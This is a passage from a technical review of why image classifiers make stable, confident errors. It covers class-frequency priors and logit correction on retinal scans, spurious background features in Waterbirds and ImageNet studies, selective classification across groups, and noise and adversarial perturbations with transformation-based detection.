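Bayes' rule shows what this does to a classifier. Let $\pi_c$ be the class prior, the frequency of class $c$, and $P(x \mid c)$ the probability of seeing image $x$ if the class is $c$. The probability of the class given the image is

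$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid c)\,\pi_c}{\sum_j P(x \mid j)\,\pi_j}$$

Dividing the result for normal by the result for drusen and taking logarithms separates the evidence in the image from the class frequencies:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{normal} \mid x)}{P(\text{drusen} \mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(x \mid \text{normal})}{P(x \mid \text{drusen})} + \ln\frac{0.472}{0.080}$$

The last term is about 1.77. A network trained with the usual logarithmic loss learns to approximate the probabilities on the left, so its logits include this term, which favors "normal". *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes how common classes supply more images and therefore more of the weight updates during training, so the weights and often the confidence come to follow the training frequencies.

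Suppose a particular image is 1.5 times as likely to occur among drusen scans as among normal scans, and ignore the other two classes. Normal scans are 5.9 times as common in the training data, so the odds are 5.9 to 1.5 in favour of "normal", a probability of about 80%. For the network to answer "drusen", the image would have to be more than 5.9 times as likely among drusen scans.

| Evidence for drusen over normal | Probability of "normal", training frequencies | Probability of "normal", equal frequencies |
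|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 86% | 50% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 to 1 | 66% | 25% |
| 5.9 to 1 | 50% | 14% |
| 10 to 1 | 37% | 9% |

Transforming the scan doesn't remove the advantage that the class imbalance gives "normal", because the last term in the equation doesn't contain $x$. If a slight blur weakens the evidence for "drusen" from 1.5 to 1.2, the log odds change by 0.22, but the 1.77 from the class frequencies stays the same. The margin for "normal" on the original scan is about 1.37, so by the flip inequality a logit displacement shorter than 0.97 can't change the prediction. With equal class frequencies, the model would have correctly predicted "drusen", but less stably, since the margin would have been only 0.41 and a displacement of 0.29 could have been enough to change the prediction.

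"Normal" is a reasonable prediction here because, at the training frequencies, 80% of scans with this evidence are normal. It becomes a poor prediction when drusen are more common than in training, or when missing a disease is worse than a false alarm.

### Correcting for the class frequencies

If the frequencies at test time are known, one can correct the logits without retraining. For each class, Kalita and Singh added the difference between the log priors:

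$$z_c' = z_c + \ln \pi_c^{\text{test}} - \ln \pi_c^{\text{train}}$$

| Class | Share of training images | Share of test images | Added to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47.2% | 25% | −0.64 |
| Neovascularization | 34.4% | 25% | −0.32 |
| Macular edema | 10.5% | 25% | +0.87 |
| Drusen | 8.0% | 25% | +1.14 |

The correction raises the drusen logit by 1.77 relative to the normal logit, which cancels the advantage "normal" had from being more common in the training data. The prediction for the example scan changes from 80% "normal" to 60% "drusen". Because the correction adds the same numbers to the logits of the original and of every transformed copy, it changes the margins but not the logit displacements.

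Before the correction, the frozen ResNet-18 identified only 12% of the drusen scans, and full fine-tuning raised this to 33%. The wrong predictions on drusen scans were as stable as any others. Averaged over all 33 runs, the correction raised drusen recall from 14% to 53%, so the networks had already extracted much of the evidence for drusen, but their predictions had not reflected it. The correction also made them label some normal scans as drusen. The average gap narrowed by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162, and improved in 32 of the 33 runs.

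This correction uses the true test frequencies, so it measures how much the prior explains, but a hospital wouldn't normally know those frequencies. Kalita and Singh therefore also estimated them from unlabelled test images with expectation-maximisation, which *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes in detail. The procedure starts from the training frequencies, adjusts every image's probabilities to the current estimate, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stabilises.

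Using estimated frequencies closed only about 15% of the gap, leaving it at −0.224, and 29 of the 33 runs improved. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the procedure assumes a calibrated and reasonably accurate classifier. The frozen networks, with accuracies near 63%, may not have met these conditions. If a network assigns almost no probability of drusen to most drusen scans, the average will underestimate how common drusen are, and the correction will be too small.

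### Making two classes rare on purpose

The validation images are an imperfect control because the original collection has about 23 scans per patient. If scans of the same patients appear in both training and validation, the validation images would be easier for a reason unrelated to class frequencies. Kalita and Singh avoided this problem by creating an imbalance themselves. On CIFAR-10, where the frozen ResNet-18 has a small gap, they trained the model's final layer with most of the bird and cat images removed and kept the test images balanced.

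| Bird and cat images kept | Accuracy | Recall, birds and cats | Label stability, birds and cats | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.863 | 0.77 | 0.87 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| 10% | 0.821 | 0.48 | 0.81 | −0.101 | −0.070 |
| 2% | 0.749 | 0.09 | 0.82 | −0.175 | −0.083 |

With 2% of the images kept, recall for birds and cats fell from 0.77 to 0.09, but label stability fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. The drop in recall would have been hard to notice from label stability alone. Even if the correct predictions were all perfectly stable, the wrong ones must have had an average label stability of at least 0.80.

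Average label stability doesn't show how many errors survived all six transformations. If every image changed class under JPEG compression but under no other transformation, label stability would be 0.83 even though no error survived all six. This is unlikely, since JPEG compression changed only about a fifth of frozen networks' predictions on CIFAR-10, but the exact number of stable errors is unknown.

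Cutting a class to 2% of its original size gives each common class an advantage of $\ln 50$, or 3.9 logits, more than twice the disadvantage of drusen in OCTMNIST. On CIFAR-10, the correction removed about 80% of the gap that the imbalance had added, or 53% of the whole gap. The 53% is comparable with the 40% on OCTMNIST, which is also a share of the whole gap.

Kalita and Singh also reweighted the test images to match the training frequencies, which brought the gap at 2% to −0.031, smaller than the −0.060 with no imbalance. Birds and cats were harder than average for this network from the start, and reweighting almost removes them from the test, so part of the improvement comes from easier images.

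This experiment is the clearest evidence that class frequencies can cause steady errors, because only the amount of bird and cat data changed. It used one network with frozen features and three random seeds. The features came from ImageNet, so the imbalance did not affect them. In a network trained end to end, a shortage of examples could also damage the features.

### The part that class frequencies don't explain

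After the correction, the average gap on OCTMNIST was still −0.162. Kalita and Singh describe the remaining gap but don't explain it. Frozen networks also had a gap of about −0.10 to −0.13 on the validation images, where the frequencies match.

Some gap is expected. Mean instability in the 28 frozen configurations across the four datasets was between 0.01 and 0.09, so any network with a higher error rate has a negative gap. The correction also can't fix errors in how a network processes the image. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives, for two classes, that an error in the log odds has the same size under the old and the new class frequencies.

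Image size is a plausible reason for such errors. Doerrich and colleagues trained ResNet-18 end to end on the scans, with an accuracy of 69% at 28 by 28 pixels and 85% at 224 by 224. The difference in class frequencies between training and test was the same at both sizes, so it can't explain the improvement. If the small image lacks the detail that distinguishes drusen, flipping or blurring it won't restore that detail, and the network may misclassify every copy in the same way. Nobody has measured whether the gap shrinks on the larger scans.

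Having too few examples of a class can do more harm than giving common classes a constant advantage in the logits. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) analyses linear classifiers with many input values and finds that noise from the common classes dominates the weights for a rare class. Adding a constant to the logits wouldn't remove that noise. In simulations with two overlapping clusters of data, *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds that confidence matched accuracy less closely as the imbalance grew.

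### Rare classes in other data

Evidence from other kinds of data mostly concerns confidence or accuracy, not stability under transformations. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) examined models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays, and that abstain when the entropy of their output is high. One model that combines both sources had an average AUROC of 0.739 for distinguishing patients with a condition from those without it. The average over all rejection thresholds was lower, at 0.705, although rejecting uncertain cases should have raised it. The problem was worst for under-represented conditions.

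They attribute this to overconfidence, citing a calibration error (the average difference between stated probability and actual frequency) of 2 percentage points for all patients but 49 for patients who had the condition. The second figure is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because their printed formula groups patients by whether they truly have the condition. If 7% of patients have it and a model gives everyone a probability of 7%, the model is perfectly calibrated, yet the formula gives an error of 93 points for patients with the condition and 7 for the others. For one condition, the model that used only health records had errors of 92 and 7 points. Such errors still show that the models gave rare conditions a low probability even in patients who had them, and an entropy check does not flag a confident prediction that a condition is absent.

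Giving rare conditions more weight in training reduced this error in all three combined models that Lechuga López and colleagues tested. It didn't reliably improve abstention, where the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. They used a single dataset and don't claim to have shown that imbalance causes the failures.

Changing class frequencies affected accuracy less in wildlife photos than in the CIFAR-10 experiment. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) compared balanced training with training on natural frequencies, which were dominated by impala in one dataset. Training on natural frequencies generally improved accuracy on common species and reduced it on rare ones, mostly by around 5 to 10%.

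Variation between runs can also carry some information about rarity. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites earlier work in which uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout was higher for rarer classes. This is compatible with the CIFAR-10 result, where label stability for birds and cats fell a little when they became rare. However, a class that is less stable on average can still contain many stable errors, and a detector that works on one image at a time has no access to the image's true class.

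## Experiments with misleading image features

Class frequencies add the same constant to the logits of every image, so changing an image can't remove their effect. But a spurious feature affects the logits only when the image contains it, so a transformation that removes the feature could expose the error. Transformations that leave it in place usually won't. Many of the experiments use backgrounds because they can be replaced without changing the object.

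### How a network learns the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

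Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The other three group sizes follow approximately from the 95% rule.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | about 3,490 | about 180 |
| Waterbird | 56 | about 1,060 |

A network that used only the background to classify the birds would get 95% of these images right. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and measured its average accuracy and its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, usually waterbirds on land.

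| Training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary, 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, 1 pass | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Group DRO, 300 passes | 97.4% | 76.9% |

After one pass, the ordinary network scored about as well as the background rule, which gets 95% accuracy on average and 0% for waterbirds on land. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but still got 40% of the worst group wrong on new images. It had probably memorised many of the 56 without learning enough about how to recognise waterbirds.

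Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) trains the network to reduce the loss on whichever group currently has the highest. It uses the same photographs and architecture, so its 86% accuracy shows that most of these birds are recognisable on land. It requires a group label for every training image.

The averages in the table weight each group by its share of the training set. A plain average over the test set would be lower, because that set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds. The test set has 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). Some of the worst-group errors are due to wrong labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a known mistake in which three landbird species are labeled "waterbird".

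### One bird under seven conditions

Suppose a test image shows a gull in a bamboo forest, and the bird's appearance is 12 times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. If the bird and the background provide independent evidence, the training frequencies give

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{landbird}\mid x)}{P(\text{waterbird}\mid x)} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}}_{\text{background, }2.9} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{3675}{1120}}_{\text{class frequencies, }1.2} - \underbrace{\ln 12}_{\text{bird, }2.5} \approx 1.6$$

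This corresponds to a probability of 0.83 for the wrong class, "landbird". The table shows how changing the image might affect the two terms that depend on it. The sizes of these effects are invented, and the log odds in every row include the 1.2 from the class frequencies.

| Change to the image | Background | Bird | Log odds of "landbird" | Probability of "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.9 | −2.5 | +1.6 | 0.83 |
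| Horizontal flip | +2.9 | −2.5 | +1.6 | 0.83 |
| Crop that trims the edges | +2.8 | −2.5 | +1.5 | 0.82 |
| Slight blur | +2.8 | −2.2 | +1.8 | 0.86 |
| Crop close around the bird | +0.8 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Plain grey background | 0 | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| Water background | −2.9 | −2.5 | −4.2 | 0.01 |

The flip, the light crop and the slight blur all leave the forest in place, so the network still predicts the wrong label. The blur even increases the network's confidence, because blurring hides details of the bill but barely affects the trees. A detector that used only these three transformations would find a label stability of 1 and accept the prediction.

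The changes in the last three rows remove or reverse the evidence from the background, and the prediction becomes "waterbird" each time. Each change targets a particular feature, chosen by someone who suspects that the network relies on it.

### Why these errors can be confident

Spurious features can also cause errors much more confident than the gull's, which had a probability of 0.83. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why, using a classifier with two input features. One always determines the class, while the other only tends to agree with it in the training data.

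Suppose the training images of one class lie at (1, 1) and those of the other at (−1, −1). A maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the training points, gives both features equal weight. Its score is their sum, which is 2 for the first class and −2 for the second. A new image at (1, −3) belongs to the first class because its first feature is 1, but its score is −2, so the classifier assigns it to the second class as confidently as it classifies a typical training image. Moving both features by up to 0.5 changes the score by at most 1, so the image stays misclassified.

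The paper is about active learning, in which a model selects the images that people label next, usually those it is least certain about. A model that is confident but wrong across a large region won't select images there, so it never receives the examples that would correct it. A person who reviews only uncertain predictions will miss these errors too.

### Rejecting doubtful predictions

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured how rejecting low-confidence predictions affects such groups. They trained standard networks on three image datasets and two text datasets in which earlier work had found spurious features, and tracked accuracy in each group as the confidence threshold rose. Average accuracy among the accepted predictions improved on all five datasets, but the worst group often did not benefit.

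| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst-group accuracy as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this celebrity's hair blond? | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
| CheXpert-device | Does this chest X-ray show fluid around the lung? | A support device, such as a chest tube | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
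| CivilComments | Is this online comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Even on MultiNLI, where accuracy improved in every group, it improved least in the worst group. When the detector accepted only half of all predictions, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst.

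In the X-ray task, such errors could harm patients. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It then does worst on patients who have the fluid but no device, and these may be the patients whose condition nobody has diagnosed. Jones and colleagues strengthened the link by selecting training images so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them.

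They also compared each detector with a hypothetical fairer one that accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions, but keeps the same share of each in every group. If a threshold keeps 60% of all right predictions and 20% of all wrong ones, the fairer detector would keep 36 right and 8 wrong predictions from a group with 60 right and 40 wrong, raising accuracy from 60% to 82%. The real detectors did substantially worse in the worst groups, where they kept more of the errors, fewer of the right predictions, or both.

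### How a higher threshold can lower accuracy

Jones and colleagues explain these results with a signed version of confidence. For two classes, if $p$ is the probability of the predicted class, the confidence score is

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is half the logit margin. The score keeps its positive sign if the prediction is right and becomes negative if it is wrong, so a probability of 0.96 gives 1.59 for a correct prediction and −1.59 for an error. A detector with threshold $\tau$ rejects everything between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. What remains is the right predictions above $\tau$ and the errors below $-\tau$. With $F(s)$ for the share of predictions whose signed score is below $s$, the accuracy among accepted predictions is

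$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}$$

Suppose signed scores follow a bell curve centred at 1 in an easy group and at −0.25 in a hard group, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Easy group: accepted | Easy group: accuracy | Hard group: accepted | Hard group: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84% | 100% | 40% |
| 1 | 52% | 96% | 33% | 32% |
| 2 | 16% | 99% | 5% | 23% |

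Raising the threshold removes the middle of each curve. In the easy group this leaves mostly the right-hand tail, which contains correct predictions. The hard group's curve sits slightly to the left of zero, so more of its left-hand tail remains than its right, and a growing share of its accepted predictions are wrong. The detector also rejects more of the hard group than of the easy group. If the easy group is much larger, the overall accuracy still rises, which hides the hard group's falling accuracy.

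Jones and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for all symmetric curves that meet a condition on their shape, which bell curves do. Accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more, and falls steadily otherwise. In CelebA, accuracy in the worst group (blond men) starts below 50% and falls, which fits this result. In Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, accuracy in the worst group starts above 50%, rises at first and then falls. The theorem doesn't apply to these two groups because their curves are skewed towards confident errors.

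Jones and colleagues tried to fix the network rather than the detector by training it with group DRO. Accuracy in the worst groups then rose consistently as the threshold rose. On MultiNLI, however, accuracy fell in two groups at very low coverage. They found wrong labels on 17 of the 20 most confident examples from these two groups, which may explain much of the fall.

### From confidence to variance

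These experiments measured confidence and didn't transform any images. They are still relevant to stability, because the flip inequality implies that confident errors are harder to overturn. But a transformation that removes the background could move the logits far enough to overturn one.

In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues did use variance, from Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs per image and a dropout rate of 10%. They accepted the predictions whose probabilities varied least. The results were similar to those with confidence on all five datasets, but slightly worse overall. Accuracy in the worst group dropped more noticeably on Waterbirds and improved much less on CheXpert-device.

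This is the closest evidence that variance-based detection fails on spurious-feature errors. In the image networks, dropout affected only the final layer, so each run kept about 90% of the features that the earlier layers extracted. If many of those features encode the background, removing a random tenth of them won't change the answer.

Dropout doesn't change the image, however, so the experiment can't show what flips or crops would do. A direct test seems to be missing from the literature, although it would take few resources. One could apply a fixed set of transformations to the waterbirds on land that a network misclassifies, then compare their label stability with that of other errors with the same logit margin. Kalita and Singh found that wrong predictions move about as far as right ones at equal margins, but none of their datasets was built around a spurious feature.

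Recent work uses Waterbirds for other purposes. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), for example, describes a method that adjusts a network while it is in use, and reports an average accuracy on Waterbirds 1.37% above that of the next-best method. This result does not show whether the remaining errors would change under transformation.

### Swapping the background

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset whose designers chose how strongly the background predicts the class. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks rely on the backgrounds in ImageNet. They sorted photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and fish, with 450 test images per class. They then cut out the main object and pasted it onto the background of another photograph, from either the same class or a random one.

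| Test images | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only, object covered | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Comparing the first row with the third would exaggerate the role of the background, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and other artefacts. The images in both middle rows have these artefacts, so the difference between those rows isolates the effect of the background's class. This difference is 6 points for the network trained on ImageNet and 14 points for the one trained on the nine classes. Across all the architectures, it ranged from 6 to 14 points with ImageNet training and from 13 to 22 points with training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether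 ImageNet's finer classes or its larger number of images explained why the two training sets gave different results, but neither accounted for much of the difference.

A background chosen to mislead the network causes many more errors than a random one. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. The most misleading insect background caused this error for 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

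They also trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. On test images with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 points more accurate than a network trained on the original photographs. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets with the same objects and different backgrounds. Breaking the link between object and background during training therefore removed most of the reliance on backgrounds, which is good evidence that the link had caused it. However, the network trained on random backgrounds was less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is useful.

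Backgrounds explain fewer ordinary mistakes than these results might suggest. Xiao and colleagues compared predictions on each original photograph with those on the object alone and the background alone. About 35% of the images were classified correctly only when the background was present, while few were misclassified because of it. In an expert review, Vasudevan and colleagues likewise attributed only a small share of genuine mistakes to the surroundings. When a benchmark's test images come from the same source as its training images, the background usually helps identify the correct class. Backgrounds become harmful when objects appear in settings that differ from those in training, such as a gull in a forest.

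### Adding noise to one region

A gentler intervention leaves the suspected feature in place and covers it with noise. Singla and Feizi (2021) did this in *Salient ImageNet* for many kinds of feature, including objects that often appear next to the labelled one. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they selected the five internal units that contributed most to predicting the class in a network trained to resist attacks. Crowd workers looked at the five training images that activated each unit most strongly and decided whether the highlighted region belonged to the object. They judged 160 of the 1,160 units to be spurious, across 93 classes. For the space bar, the miniskirt and the seatbelt, all five units were spurious.

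Singla and Feizi then added noise to the highlighted regions and measured how far the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell. If $x$ is the image, $m$ a mask that is near 1 inside the region and near 0 elsewhere, $z$ random noise and $\sigma$ its strength, the altered image is

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For the drake, a male duck, the network started at 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any part of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region did at least 20 points more damage than noise on some part of the object.

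The criterion behind the count of 34 favors the hypothesis, because it requires only one harmful spurious region and one unimportant part of the object among the five features. Each test also used the 65 training images in which the feature was strongest, so the effect on typical images is probably smaller. But four standard networks lost about as much accuracy when Singla and Feizi covered all the spurious regions they had found as when they covered all the object regions they had found.

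Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, used complete outlines of the objects instead. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. They added noise to the object or to everything around it, at seven strengths with ten random trials each, on about 5,000 test images per network. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ their average, relative foreground sensitivity is

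$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that average, so the measure runs from −1 to 1. A network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise has an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. Positive values mean the network depends more on the object than on the background.

On average, networks depended more on the object than on the background, which is more reassuring than Singla and Feizi's result. Part of the difference may be that Singla and Feizi aimed their noise at features the network was known to use. For birds and ships in RIVAL10, however, networks were often more sensitive to noise in the background. ResNets trained on adversarial images relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ResNets did, so resistance to small attacks doesn't imply attention to the right features. Networks trained by contrastive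 methods, which learn without class labels, also had a lower RFS. One of these was CLIP, an early large model trained on pictures with accompanying text. That result is from 2022 and may not hold for the larger models released since then.

The network classified most of the images in these experiments correctly before noise was added. A large drop in accuracy therefore shows that the network relies on a feature to classify images correctly, but the experiments do not count any errors the feature causes on other images.

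### When a transformation reaches the feature

In the gull example, the classifier no longer predicted the wrong label on the close crop. If a set of transformations includes such crops, the prediction will vary across the transformed copies, and a variance-based detector can flag it. Errors caused by spurious features are therefore stable only under transformations that preserve those features, and a detector that uses transformations that remove them could find many of these errors.

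Choosing those transformations is difficult because correct predictions can also depend on the background. Suppose the same gull appears on water, and the network correctly predicts "waterbird" with a log odds of 4.2. If a detector swaps the water for forest, the prediction changes to "landbird" with a log odds of 1.6. Swapping the background therefore flags the gull in both settings. This shows that the network relies on the background, but it doesn't show which prediction is wrong.

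A grey background does separate the two gulls. The prediction for the gull from the forest changes from "landbird" to "waterbird", while the prediction for the gull from the lake stays "waterbird". But a real network's training images rarely show objects on plain grey, so it may respond unpredictably. Singla and Feizi avoided blacking out regions for this reason. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) puts cut-out objects on three neutral backgrounds (black, white and random noise), which would show whether a result depends on the background.

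A detector that rejected every prediction that changed when the background was swapped could raise many false alarms. In Xiao and colleagues' test, about 35% of images were classified correctly in the original but misclassified on a random background. The detector would reject all of these correct predictions and catch few errors. Close crops can also cause false alarms because they can remove part of the object, as in Shanmugam and colleagues' flower photographs.

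The main limitation of these experiments is that someone has to suspect the feature first. A hospital that knows about chest tubes can mask them and see whether the diagnosis changes. Flipping and slightly rotating the X-ray doesn't help if nobody has thought of the tubes, because they stay in every copy. Singla and Feizi's method reduces the guesswork, since workers only have to judge features that a network already uses, but it still took 1,160 tasks with five workers each to examine five features per class in fewer than a quarter of ImageNet's classes.

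Some features also aren't confined to a region that could be cropped or masked. Singla and Feizi note that their method may miss signals such as gender or race, which heatmaps don't show. In CelebA, the network performs worst on blond men, and no simple crop of a face photograph would remove the signs of gender while leaving the hair unchanged.

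## Experiments that alter the test image by noise or attack

Random noise covers the whole image, so cropping or masking doesn't remove it, but a slight blur removes some of it. If noise caused an error, a mild transformation can therefore change the prediction by removing some of the noise. Deliberate attacks also spread small changes over the whole image, and mild transformations disrupt many of them just as easily, unless the attacker designed them to withstand transformation.

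### When noise causes the error

Kalita and Singh tested stability scores on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and weather effects, each at five strengths. They used 14 networks trained end to end. The check applied its usual six mild transformations to the damaged images.

Over all 19 kinds of damage, the consistency score ranked errors slightly worse than confidence did (AUROC 0.828 against 0.835). But on the four kinds of noise, it beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. A score that used only the slight blur did best on noise, with 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin.

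An invented example shows why blurring helps. A network labels two noisy photographs "frog", each by a margin of 3 logits. The first shows a bird. Its shape favours "bird" by 2 logits, but the noise favours "frog" by 5. The second shows a frog, and its whole margin comes from the shape. Suppose a slight blur removes 70% of the effect of the noise and 10% of the effect of the shape. In the first photograph, the blur reduces the noise's effect to 1.5 logits and the shape's effect to 1.8, so the prediction changes to "bird". In the second, "frog" still leads by 2.7.

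The two predictions started with the same margin, but the blur moved the incorrect one much further. This violates Kalita and Singh's redundancy condition, which roughly held on ordinary photographs.

Stability helped most where the networks were most overconfident. Under noise, their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points. Across the 19 kinds of damage, this gap had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the benefit of adding stability to a fitted statistical model that already used confidence. The benefit on noisy images depended strongly on which labelled images Kalita and Singh used to fit the model.

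| Images used for fitting | Change in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other damage, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Other damage, without any noise | +0.002 |
| Undamaged images | +0.009 |

On undamaged images, stability adds hardly any information beyond confidence, so a model fitted on them gives stability little weight. The model keeps that weighting on noisy images, which need a different one. Including stability can even make the ranking of errors worse if the model was fitted on the wrong kind of damage. On blurred images, a model fitted without any blur ranked errors worse by 0.046 when it included stability.

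Kalita and Singh conclude that stability helps only under a shift that someone has already observed and labelled. That is true of the fitted model, but the score from blur alone needs no fitting, so someone who knows that a camera produces noisy pictures could use it without collecting labelled mistakes. The 0.878 is probably a little optimistic, since blur was the best of six transformations on the same images. A user who doesn't know what kind of damage to expect would do better with plain confidence.

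### Why attacked images are confident but fragile

An attacker who knows the network can mislead it with much smaller changes than random noise would need. In projected gradient descent, a standard attack, a program adjusts the pixels in small steps that increase the network's error, while keeping the total change to each colour value within a fixed limit. A limit of 2/255 allows a change of at most 2 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, which is hard to see.

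The attack is so effective because its changes all push the margin in the same direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose that raising any of them by a fixed amount shifts the margin equally, upwards for some values and downwards for others. If the attacker moves every value in the harmful direction, the effects add up. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. Changes that move the margin by 10 logits in the attack would typically move it by about 0.18 if their directions were random. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) derives a similar square-root factor for networks whose decision boundaries are sufficiently flat.

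This also means that faint random noise is a poor way to undo an attack. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) reports that moving an image completely out of an adversarial region took considerably stronger noise than the distortion that had put it there. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes a similar pattern around typical images, where the decision boundary is far away in most random directions.

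Blur and JPEG compression remove fine detail, which weakens the attack's coordinated pattern. A rotation or flip instead moves the pattern to pixels where it no longer has the intended effect. If an attack turns a 4-logit lead for the true class into a 6-logit lead for a wrong one, it has moved the margin by 10 logits. A blur that removes 70% of that shift restores the correct class, as long as it leaves the evidence from the object intact.

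Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under noise and errors under attack are two forms of one phenomenon. For example, suppose a classifier's decision boundary is flat, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per colour value causes errors on 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image. The boundary is then 2.33 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.23, whereas a typical noise vector is about 5.5 long. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary can therefore cause an error with a change about 1/24 as long as the noise.

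Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, attribute the fragility of attacked images to their closeness to a decision boundary. These images can be close to a boundary even though the model classifies them with high confidence. The boundary is close in pixel distance, because undoing a barely visible change restores the correct class, but the logits change so steeply in that direction that the margin is large.

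### Detecting attacks that ignore the detector

Kalita and Singh attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images in each of 42 runs. The attack did not account for the stability check. The table shows how well different scores separated clean images from attacked ones.

| Score (AUROC, clean or attacked) | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score, six transformations | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
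| Consistency score, faint noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Distance of internal features from training data | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of internal features, six transformations | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

At a budget of 2/255, the consistency score reached 0.83 and confidence reached 0.37. Kalita and Singh had predicted before the experiment that consistency would score higher, and it did in every run at every budget. It also ranked errors better than confidence on a mixture of clean and attacked images, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.32.

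The values for confidence lie below 0.5 because the attack makes wrong predictions more confident than most clean ones. Reversing the score to flag unusually confident predictions would give 0.977 at the largest budget. But this detector would reject the clearest clean images first, and an attacker could evade it by stopping the attack at an ordinary level of confidence.

The third row shows how much the choice of transformation matters. The faint noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels, slightly more than the smallest attack. On its own, it barely separates clean images from images attacked at that smallest size. At 8/255, attacked images are steadier under noise than clean ones in 94% of pairs. Against larger attacks, a detector that used only random noise would therefore rate the attacked images as more trustworthy than the clean ones. Many of these attacked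 images are presumably stable errors under noise, even though the attacker did not try to stabilise them.

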